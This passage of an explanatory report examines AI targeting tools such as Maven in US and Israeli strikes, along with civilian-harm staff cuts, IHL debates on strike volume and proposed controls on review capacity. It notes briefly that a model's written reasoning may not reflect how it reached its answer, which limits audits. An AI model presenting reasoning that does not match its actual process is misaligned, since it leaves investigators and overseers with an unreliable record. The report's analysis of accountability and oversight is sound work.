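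People may still need to check the AI's output. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries link several algorithms, so one program's errors feed into the next. Adding sources to a target's file doesn't help much if they all depend on the same early mistake.

AI mostly saves time for analysts. A lawyer with 100 files to read benefits from that time only if the army trains analysts to take on part of the review.

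### What armies say they want the time for

Public statements mostly emphasise speed and volume. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Moore as saying of Maven in early 2024, "We've certainly had more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days". She may have been referring partly to an increase in fighting. In June 2025, an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool for urgent targets, with the stated aims of reducing cognitive load and speeding up parts of the process. Reducing cognitive load could improve a reviewer's judgement, but only if the next target doesn't arrive immediately.

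AI can greatly reduce preparation time. According to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, an official at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, said that a tool built during the Iran war summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds. The same job used to take four to five people hours, the official said. These figures have not been independently confirmed, and the tool handles logistics, not strikes.

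There are some signs that militaries have used the time AI saves in targeting to process more targets. Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armies reduce civilian harm, for example by modelling how a given weapon would damage a water system. But she saw a tension between speed and thoroughly examining who lives near a target. She cited a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel had used AI to keep up the pace of strikes in Gaza after exhausting the targets it had compiled before the war. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, quotes an American officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

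David Deptula, the retired general who objected to casualty allowances of zero, supports using tools like Palantir's in campaigns with a handful of strikes a day. He wouldn't use them in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He reasons that few civilians would be near an invasion fleet or a deeply buried command post. That is probably true, but he also mentions cutting lines of communication, and roads and railways run through towns. If other commanders agree with him, armies would make the least use of these tools for extra scrutiny in the wars with the most targets.

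### Cuts to American civilian-harm and legal staff

The number of reviewers an army keeps also shows how it intends to use the saving. In 2022, after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes work done under the plan before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were and detailed analysis of the risks to them. Better data could help specialists do this work well.

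The administration instead cut its civilian-harm specialists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced their number from about 200 to fewer than 40, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz, relaying Politico. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept, reports that the programme's main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) that the Pentagon also removed these specialists from the teams that develop targets and closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command.

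Most of these figures come from leaks or from the administration's opponents. The best-supported one is Central Command's reduction from ten people to one, which The Intercept (2026) attributes to its commander, Cooper. US forces struck an average of 344 targets a day in the first month of the Iran war. One specialist reviewing all of them in 12-hour days would have had about two minutes for each, while ten would have had about 21. Many targets would not need a specialist, and other staff also estimate civilian harm, so the real difference depends on how well the cases that needed a specialist reached the one who remained.

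Zougla's *Ο Χέγκσεθ αγνόησε τις προειδοποιήσεις στρατιωτικών κλείνοντας το γραφείο εποπτείας των αμάχων* cites a Politico report that Hegseth also dismissed some of the lawyers who advise commanders early in the administration and announced further cuts to them in March 2026. The article gives no figures for lawyers who review targets, so the effect on them is unclear. According to the article, senior officers, including Michael Kurilla, then the head of Central Command, had opposed the cuts to civilian-harm staff, partly because they thought those staff saved military resources.

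The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that officials had been shutting down parts of the plan and might be violating federal law, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Lawmakers pressed the Army's leaders on this at a hearing (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). Just Security reports that the 2027 budget request appears to contain no dedicated money for the work, after the Pentagon estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million.

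The Pentagon says it is reorganising these offices and moving their functions into the combatant commands. Service members now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. A defence official claimed that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Under the model, this could be true, because fewer people with better tools can give each target as much attention as a larger staff did. But the Pentagon cut the staff shortly before a campaign that sharply increased the number of targets, and it has published no comparison of the old and new assessments.

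Software also can't use records that nobody keeps. On the day the inspector general's report appeared, Cooper said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. According to The Intercept (2026), the inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database that could have served that purpose.

### Strikes that AI stopped or changed

No army seems to have published a list of targets it rejected, or strikes it moved to another hour, because of something the software found. Such a list would be the best evidence for the argument. The closest thing to it is a report that the tools Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike caught some anomalies, but the report doesn't say whether commanders dropped any targets as a result.

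One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's withdrawal had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Maven played no part in that strike, so nobody can test the claim. A better detector might have spotted the children, but it might also have marked the aid worker's car without correcting the wrong explanation of his movements.

Noticing more can lead to more attacks, as it did during a raid in Syria in October 2019. While American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the drone feeds had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his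 right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book and doesn't show whether anybody used the software to check who was in the vehicle.

Recent models can also fail to recognise a protected site. Vals AI, a testing company, gave general-purpose models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children on a playground, and asked them to mark military targets. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of ordinary runs, though results varied widely between companies' models. Central Command does not use these systems, and asking a model for military targets makes it more likely to mark some. The models might have done better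 if separately asked to look for schools. Still, a unit that relied on such a model to warn it about a protected site would often have received no warning.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, compares civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, and the last row is calculated by dividing them.

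| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier share amounts to only about nine strikes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

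Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven made strikes safer. The study can't establish that Maven made them more dangerous either, because other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

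A later surge in Somalia shows that policy can sharply increase strikes without new software. US forces carried out ten strikes there in 2024, according to DeCamp's *U.S. Launches Airstrikes in Somalia as Bombing Campaign Continues* (2026), and 124 in 2025, after Hegseth relaxed the rules. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the rise to his directive. Maven had been in use for years by then, so its arrival cannot explain a twelvefold increase.

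It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven during the study period. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Shabibi could not separate those strikes from the others. The early software also only marked objects in drone video. It did not search for protected sites, and today's argument for closer scrutiny depends on such searches.

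The strike counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia, and that a Somali government reference to "international partners" doesn't prove that the United States carried out a strike.

The Intercept's article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but did not address the figures for Somalia in the published reply. Africa Command has acknowledged four civilian deaths in the two years after Maven's arrival, while Airwars recorded at least 79. In early 2020, Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents listed reports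 of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. It later added a father and his baby, killed in February 2019, according to The War Horse.

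## Whether speed and volume can themselves break the law

No treaty limits how many attacks an army may carry out in a day. An army that uses the time software saves to strike more targets, rather than to examine each one for longer, doesn't break the law by that choice alone. Some lawyers hold that only the individual decisions can be lawful or unlawful. Others treat a very high rate of attack as evidence that nobody made the required checks, or argue that a force must not attack targets faster than its reviewers can assess them. The most sceptical writers think that when targets arrive in bulk, individual assessment can become a formality even if every strike has a complete file.

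Counting the publications overstates the number of independent critics. Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University co-wrote four of the works discussed here, and a fifth cites her.

### Judging each decision alone

The text of the Protocol supports the first view fairly well, because most of the duties in Article 57 apply to attacks. On this view, a commander who approves 500 strikes has a separate duty for each and breaks the law only where a decision falls short. Israel's position on total civilian casualties, described earlier, rests on the same view. Megan Ezekannagha, the artillery officer and law student, comes close to it in the second part of her Lieber Institute article, where she writes that the law of war sets no minimum standard of precautions beyond what is feasible.

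Some American military lawyers want the law to require little beyond its written rules in a war against an enemy such as China. Modirzadeh (2025), in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, describes their project from doctrine, planning documents and conversations with legal advisers. She writes that they put operational speed and the military's own judgement ahead of outside scrutiny and extensive rules on protecting civilians. Her title quotes Charles Pede, then the US Army's chief lawyer, who also warned that "we must not tie our hands". Supporters call the project a modest clarification, while Modirzadeh sees a far-reaching attempt to change how the law is interpreted. Even the written law, which Pede asked his audience to go back to, requires commanders to take feasible precautions.

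Judging each decision alone lets every officer know what he must do, whatever his colleagues are doing. But what is "feasible" depends on the time available, which someone else may have set. If headquarters orders 500 strikes and each officer has two minutes per target, every officer can say that he did everything feasible in two minutes.

### Lack of time that the attacker created

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, accepts that the feasibility of precautions depends on circumstances, including operational constraints. But it argues that a party cannot create a shortage of time, such as by choosing an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for checking, and then use that shortage to excuse its failure to take precautions.

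The briefing supports this point with a law article, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025), and cites no court judgment. The point is therefore an argument about how to read the law, and perhaps no court has accepted it yet.

Article 57 gives the argument some support because it requires an attacker to take feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack as well as in verifying the target. Suppose a commander decides on Monday to strike 500 targets on Tuesday, although the staff can properly review only 100. On Monday the commander can still change the plan. By Tuesday, the officer reviewing a target has two minutes and no way to get more. Whether the attacker had time therefore depends on which day a court considers. Lawyers could dispute whether a daily number of strikes is a "method of attack", but the duties fall on those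 who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so it is hard to exclude Monday's decision.

The argument applies very differently to a crew under fire and to a planned strike. An artillery crew being shelled by an enemy launcher may have a minute to respond. Ezekannagha writes that the law allows the crew to take fewer precautions, provided that the commander judges in good faith. Staff who plan to bomb the house where a low-ranking fighter sleeps every night can wait a day to find out who else lives there, and will probably lose nothing by waiting. If an officer spends only two minutes reviewing the house because 400 other targets are due that night, the workload causes the shortage of time, and nothing about this target requires it. Even Ezekannagha, who thinks there is no fixed minimum of precautions, expects more care from staff planning such a strike.

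Human Rights Watch's principle needs a limit because attackers nearly always choose when to fight. An army that launches an offensive has, in a sense, created the danger its crews face. IHL binds both sides equally, so this doesn't deprive the crew of its plea. A workable test would be whether the force could have relieved the pressure on this particular strike without giving up the military advantage it expected. It could not have done so in the crew's case, but it probably could have in the case of the house.

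Defenders of a fast campaign can reply that speed has military value. If an air force hits radars, headquarters and missile sites on one night, the enemy has less chance to scatter or fire back. This saves the attacker's soldiers and any civilians those missiles would have killed. A shorter war may also kill fewer civilians, although a faster campaign may not shorten the war. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* accepts that the importance and urgency of destroying a target can affect which precautions are feasible. But the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that greater speed can increase miscalculation and escalation, which endanger combatants as well as civilians.

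The value of speed differs from target to target. Suppose a plan lists 1,000 targets, of which 200 would move or fire back if left until the second day, and reviewers have 100 hours of working time a day. (These numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Targets on the first night | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Strike everything at once | 1,000 | 6 minutes |
| Strike the urgent 200 first | 200 | 30 minutes |

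Under the second plan, the force strikes the other 800 targets over the next four days, also with 30 minutes of review each. This keeps surprise where it matters most. The delay may still be a disadvantage, for example if the enemy empties a depot on the second day. A commander who can identify such a disadvantage for a particular target has a military reason to hurry, but the length of the list is not a reason to hurry any one target on it.

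Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that speed could also change the standard by which courts judge it. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done. If most commanders use software that leaves two minutes per target, two minutes may start to look reasonable, and the disputed practice would then help set the standard for its own legality. Woodcock and Dorsey present this as a risk and insist that the duties themselves stay the same. A court could avoid this circularity by asking what a commander could practicably have done, which doesn't depend on what other commanders usually do.

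### Constant care and the pace of a whole force

The duty of constant care covers military operations in general, so it is the most likely source of a duty to keep the pace of attacks within what staff can review. The ICRC applies constant care to the development and use of AI decision support. Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within the "cognitive capacities of users". Together, these views suggest that an army is not taking constant care if it orders 500 strikes a day knowing that its staff can check only 100 proposed targets.

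Neither organisation quite says that existing law contains such a rule. The sentence about cognitive capacities is a recommendation to states. The ICRC proposes limiting the number of engagements only for autonomous weapons, as part of a new treaty, and describes the new limits as additional to existing law. This is evidence against reading a numerical cap into the duty of constant care, but it is weak because states often write down in detail what an older rule already required in general terms.

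Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare for legality, but reviewing the software alone doesn't settle whether its use is lawful. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review. They see the problem mainly in how staff use the output, especially its speed and volume. A program that works acceptably when ten analysts examine 50 proposals a day may not do so when the same ten receive 500, even if the code is unchanged. They add that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later used it for targeting, so a review of the original purpose might not cover the later one.

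Ezekannagha accepts part of this argument, that an organisation can fail without a bad decision by any one officer. She writes that when units build proportionality into software settings and standing procedures, failing to maintain those procedures risks "systemic noncompliance", even if individual commanders act in good faith. She is more concerned with poor maintenance than with excessive speed.

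The school strike in Minab may be an example. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. According to him, analysts routinely warned that records had gone years without review, but their leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

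If this one person's testimony is accurate, the failure began years before the war, and the officer who approved the strike was the last person in a long chain. The case therefore supports the argument based on constant care better than one based on the pace of the first night.

The question here is whether the state broke the law, not whether any person committed a crime. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If one office knew that a building had become a school and another office approved the strike, their failure to communicate is a poor excuse for the state. To convict someone, a criminal court would have to establish what that person knew and intended, and evidence that the whole process was too fast doesn't establish that.

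### What a high strike rate can prove

A high volume of attacks can be evidence that a force broke the law, even if the volume itself is lawful. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that, at the reported pace of the Iran campaign, software using outdated records could produce many potentially unlawful decisions before staff could do the required verification. An outsider who sees that pace might infer that nobody did the verification.

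The inference depends on figures that the critics report differently. Woodcock and Dorsey write that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. In sworn testimony, the Pentagon mentioned 2,000 targets in 96 hours and credited Maven. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Dorsey and Luke Moffett write that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. Two months later, Woodcock and Dorsey described that rate as an ambition. Kurilla, the command's former head, spoke of 1,000 every 24 hours.

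The command reported striking 11,000 targets in the first month. At 1,000 an hour, it would have produced that many targets in 11 hours, so the hourly figure can't be a rate of strikes.

The weight of the inference also depends on how often careful forces reach the same rate, for example because they have a large staff or files prepared in advance. In terms of probability:

odds that checks were skipped = odds beforehand × (chance of this evidence if skipped ÷ chance of this evidence if made)

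Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a force is skipping checks, which is odds of about 0.43. The observer then learns that the force strikes 400 targets a day, and believes that 80 per cent of careless forces would reach that rate but only 40 per cent of careful ones. The odds double to 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent. That is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not establish that the force is skipping checks.

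Review records would change the estimate much more than the strike rate does. The observer might expect reviewers to close most files within 30 seconds in 90 per cent of careless forces and 5 per cent of careful ones. If logs show that they did, the probability that the force is careless rises to 94 per cent. The observer might also expect reviewers to change or reject 15 per cent of proposals for specific reasons in 5 per cent of careless forces and 50 per cent of careful ones. If the logs show this instead, the probability falls to 8 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but real records would probably also matter more than a strike rate.

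A force that wanted to rebut the inference would need three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Would help to rebut it | Would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Rosters showing who reviewed targets, for how long, and what work they had finished before the campaign | The total headcount of a targeting directorate |
| Files | Dated sources, a record of which ones the reviewer opened, and reasons specific to the target | Identical wording in hundreds of files, or entries made after the strike |
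| Rejections | Proposals rejected, delayed or changed, with reasons, and tests of how many planted errors reviewers catch | A rejection rate without reasons |

Staffing figures show only that an army had time for careful review, so it would also need files showing that the review took place. An army with 50 minutes available for each target could still spend only 20 seconds on it. A low rejection rate would not defeat the army's case if earlier staff had already removed the bad proposals and the army could produce records of that too.

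The Israeli army's defenders describe a process that ought to leave such traces. According to the article in *JUSTICE*, a commander evaluating a possible target must consider the underlying sensor data, when images were taken and the intercepted communications, and then apply professional discretion. If commanders did this, access logs could show which images and intercepts they opened before approving a strike. The Canadian think tank CIGI, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that documentation should support independent review and not just internal record keeping. The army can't rebut an inference that outsiders have drawn by citing records that only it can read.

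Secrecy makes it harder to decide who should have to prove what. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more on inference when another state's exclusive control of territory prevented it from getting direct proof. A lawyer could argue that the same should apply when only the attacker holds the targeting files. But the court also required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt, and a strike rate alone falls well short of that. The rate becomes nearly conclusive only if, given the number of reviewers and their hours, they had too little time even to read the files.

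### Individual files for uniform bombing

A complete set of files might also mislead. A 2026 sociological article in *Big Data & Society* argues that AI supplied individual justifications for bombing that was in fact uniform. In older area bombing, planners marked out a district and bombed whatever was in it. With enough data, software can attach a separate reason to almost every building in the same district, such as a suspect's phone, a relative's address or a possible tunnel. The damage may be much the same, but each strike now has its own target number and explanation.

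Other critics of the campaign in Gaza make similar arguments. *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, published by 4S, a scholarly society for the social study of science, argues that if Israel treats the whole surface of Gaza as cover for tunnels, and every tunnel as a lawful target, then all of Gaza becomes open to attack. It argues that the army therefore needed a constant supply of targets, which the Gospel provided. It also reports that the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, acknowledged that the emphasis was on damage rather than accuracy. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes a description of the result as "carpet bombing without losing the legitimacy of a data-driven assault". Its own, more careful claim is that AI did not cause the civilian toll but amplified existing failures and obscured who was accountable for them.

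Dorsey and Moffett explain how this could happen without anyone inventing evidence. They argue that data-driven associations and behavioural patterns widen what an army regards as targetable, producing "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". Woodcock and Dorsey add that reviewers increasingly approve the software's outputs instead of questioning the underlying intelligence. An officer could then approve a file in which every sentence is true without asking whether those facts make the building a military objective.

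The Israeli military rejects the accusation. In a statement to the Washington Post, published by the NZ Herald, it said that its tools had, "if anything", minimised collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. This answers the claim that machines chose the targets alone, but not the criticism that the files are a formality, because those critics already assume that an officer signed them.

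A better test is whether the reason in a file could have led to a different decision. Consider two districts in a city governed by an armed group, again with invented numbers:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With recent evidence of military use | 300 | 30 |
| With any recorded link to the group | 800 | 780 |
| Bombed | 700 | 690 |

Every bombed building has a file that correctly records a link to the group. But nearly four-fifths of all buildings have such a link, so it barely helps distinguish the buildings an army should attack from the rest. If the army had chosen targets based on evidence of military use, it would have struck District A about ten times as often as District B. The nearly equal totals suggest that something else determined the number of strikes, and that the files were produced afterwards.

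Nobody outside the Israeli military has the data for the middle two rows for Gaza. Satellite images of damage can't replace it, because they also record ground fighting, demolitions and blast from neighbouring strikes. Heavy destruction can also have a lawful explanation, if fighters used most of the buildings in a district. The testimony about "power targets" makes the theory of uniform bombing plausible, because a source said that every tower held something the army could call military. Proving the theory would require the files on buildings the army considered and spared, as well as those it bombed.

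If the files were a formality, finding a breach would not require a new rule on volume, because the duty to verify concerns what the attacker actually did. An officer who signed without checking has broken that duty even if the building later turns out to have been a military headquarters. A two-line record is not a breach if the officer checked properly.

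## Proposals to tie the number of strikes to the capacity to check them

An army that wants to strike only what it has checked must limit its target list to what its reviewers have time to check. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 80 hours a day, enough to check 60 isolated radar sites at 20 minutes each and 30 occupied buildings at two hours each. A commander who wants to add ten more buildings that day needs another 20 hours of review, and can get them by bringing in three more reviewers or by leaving all the radar sites until the next day.

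No government or campaign group appears to have published a detailed rule of this kind. An army or a legislature could build one from several controls, though a unit under pressure could get round any of them. (The numbers in the examples are invented.)

### A cap on approvals per reviewer

A cap might limit each reviewer to approving 24 targets in an eight-hour shift. It is meant for cases where headquarters orders more strikes than its staff can examine. An army with too few reviewers would have to spread its strikes over more days.

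If the cap counts only approvals, a reviewer can still rush through 200 proposals at under two and a half minutes each and approve 24 of them. If it counts every proposal examined, each rejection uses up a place that could have gone to a strike, which gives a unit under pressure a reason to approve. Counting every proposal is probably safer because it at least leaves time to review each one, but it needs a separate check that reviewers still reject bad ones.

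Staff could evade either version of the cap by listing six buildings as one "compound", or by letting untrained people approve targets. A cap also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time it gives them, since a reviewer could approve 24 targets in eight minutes and do nothing for the rest of the shift.

### Minimum minutes or minimum steps

Requiring a minimum review time would not fully solve this problem, because the same minimum can be too long for one target and too short for another. If every target had to get 20 minutes, a crew under fire from a launcher that will drive off in five minutes would have to break the rule or let the launcher escape, although IHL would allow a much quicker check. For a block of 40 flats, 20 minutes comes to 30 seconds per flat, which is too little to find out who is at home. The rule could also make the review of the flats worse, because an officer who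 has reached the minimum may feel entitled to stop.

Minimum steps that depend on the type of target work better:

| Target | Steps before approval | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher firing at troops | Confirm where the fire comes from, and look for civilians nearby | 1–3 minutes |
| Isolated radar site, planned strike | Check a recent image, a second source and the no-strike list | 20 minutes |
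| Suspected fighter at home | Check his present role, confirm he is there, find out who lives with him, and consider striking elsewhere | Several hours |
| Occupied block of flats | Confirm present military use, estimate who is on each floor, and compare weapons, hours and warnings | Several hours or days |

Most of the delay falls on the last two types, which can often wait. The easiest way to evade the checks is to label a planned target "urgent" so that the short list applies. A commander could guard against this by requiring a written reason why the target could not wait, and by asking questions if the share of strikes labelled urgent suddenly doubles. Staff can also evade the checks by ticking off steps they haven't taken.

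The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. This would stop an army from relying on one early check of a whole list, but the memo sets no time limit and doesn't specify what a careful review involves.

### Legal advisers in proportion to targets

A staffing ratio might require one legal adviser on duty for every 20 strikes a day that put civilians at risk. It addresses the imbalance that arises when software saves analysts' time and sends more files to the same few lawyers. At 400 such strikes a day, an army would need 20 advisers on duty. It can't train that many in a week, so the ratio would slow strikes most at the start of a war. The ratio would also go beyond IHL, which doesn't require a lawyer to review every strike.

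An army could meet the ratio on paper by counting vacant posts, or lawyers who spend the day on disciplinary cases. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026), which reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. The office doesn't review targets, but its vacancies show why a ratio should count hours worked on targeting rather than positions.

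### Blind second reviews and planted errors

A blind second review of a sample addresses the danger that reviewers simply follow the software. If an army strikes 400 targets a day and a second team re-examines 5 per cent of them for an hour each, the work takes 20 hours a day. Suppose one approved target in 20 is wrong and the second team recognises every mistake. A day's sample of 20 would contain no wrong targets about one day in three. A week's sample of 140 should contain about seven, enough to reveal a problem.

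If the second team checks the sample before the strikes, 20 targets a day have to wait, but the army can cancel any that were wrongly chosen. If it works afterwards, the check delays no strikes, but the people in the wrongly chosen buildings are already dead. A unit could evade the check by steering easy files into the sample, so somebody outside the unit should draw it at random.

Planting errors in the files addresses inattentive approval more directly, and it could also help set the cap. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors when they see 20 files a shift, 43 when they see 40, and 25 when they see 80. The commander then has a reason to set the limit near 40 files a shift. Few other methods would tie the number of strikes to what reviewers can do.

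Commanders could spoil the test by warning staff when it is coming or by running it only on quiet nights. One planted file in 50 takes about 2 per cent of reviewers' time, so the test slows reviews only slightly. However, a false target could get somebody killed if it were mistaken for a real one.

### Records of time and rejections

Every other control depends on records, because without them nobody can tell whether a unit obeyed its cap or took the required steps. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) also reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer, urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He warned that it can be hard to reconstruct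 how a complex system reached a recommendation.

Automatic logs take almost no time, but they are easy to game. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and a unit can raise its rejection rate by adding absurd proposals. A log of which images and intercepts the reviewer opened is harder to fake than a record of how long the file was open. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want armies to keep the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. This would help investigators if the written reasoning matches how the model reached its answer, which isn't guaranteed.

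Current American practice falls well short of this. Central Command, as noted earlier, could not say what role AI played in its 2024 strikes in Iraq. The GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all concern targeting.

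### A pause after grave civilian harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes that when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system involved should be automatically suspended from comparable missions. An independent review of the data and the approval process would follow, along with a public account of the system's role. Hudson compares this to the way software companies stop releasing new features once failures pass an agreed level.

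The rule is meant to stop an army from repeating a mistake before anyone has understood it. After the Minab school strike, for example, commanders kept choosing targets in Iran while the investigation's interviews stayed restricted. To avoid a pause, an army could dispute the death toll, define "comparable missions" narrowly, or deny that AI was involved, which is hard to disprove if nobody kept records.

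A pause could slow a campaign more than any other control. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the about 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Suspending Maven entirely would have halted much of the campaign or pushed staff back to slower methods, which show fewer sources on one screen and might have led to more mistakes. An enemy would also have a reason to stage an incident or endanger civilians to trigger a pause. Suspending only the part under suspicion would limit both problems. After Minab, the United States could have stopped planned strikes on fixed sites with overdue records while its forces continued to defend themselves against missiles.

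The ICRC's 2025 advice to the UN, which Hudson cites, instead recommends retesting or suspending an AI system when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legal compliance. This trigger fits the problem better, since a strike that kills many people may have been lawful and a near miss may expose a serious fault. But it depends on somebody inside the army admitting the concern, whereas outsiders can often document deaths, so an army could use both triggers.

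### The bills in the US Senate

US senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and Just Security compared them in July. The table shows the provision in each bill that comes closest to addressing the review of individual targets.

| Bill | Sponsors | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Sort AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need to reduce risks to life |
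| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Forbid autonomous weapons to use lethal force without appropriate human judgement, with a waiver |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Keep records of targeting decisions |
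| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Study when AI improves or weakens people's performance |

None of these bills sets a minimum review time or limits the number of targets. Just Security concludes that the proposed legislation doesn't address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations, and notes that the US military tends to resist such restrictions. Gillibrand's bill would add review time for some targets, but only where something marks the output as doubtful, so a mistake made with high confidence would get no extra review. Schiff's wording would let one commander answer for a whole category of strikes, so naming a commander wouldn't prove that the commander had looked at each target. The study in the last bill could provide evidence for a cap, since it would have to identify the conditions under which AI makes staff worse at their jobs.

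### The defence authorisation bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so that bill is the most likely way for any of these proposals to become law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Kelly had added his provision to the Senate version. The following month, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that the committee had approved the AI rules.

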